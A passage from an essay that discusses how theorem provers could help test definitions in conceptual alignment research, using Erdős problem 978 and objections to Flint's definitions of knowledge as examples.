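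Mathematicians have an advantage even outside translation. When contributors tried to formalise Erdős problem 978, they found that the question needed several extra conditions, which the website now includes. They could agree on these conditions because they excluded cases the question was plainly not about. Flint's readers disagreed about whether the rock was such a case. If two reviewers disagree about that, an "error rate" for definitions of knowledge would depend on who did the marking.

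Using provers to look for flaws in a definition may carry over better to conceptual alignment research, since it automates part of the Breaker's role in the builder and breaker method. A prover could have found the short theorem behind the coin-toss objection to Flint's third definition. But someone would still have had to recognise the theorem as a problem, because counting coin tosses as knowledge is absurd but not a mathematical error.
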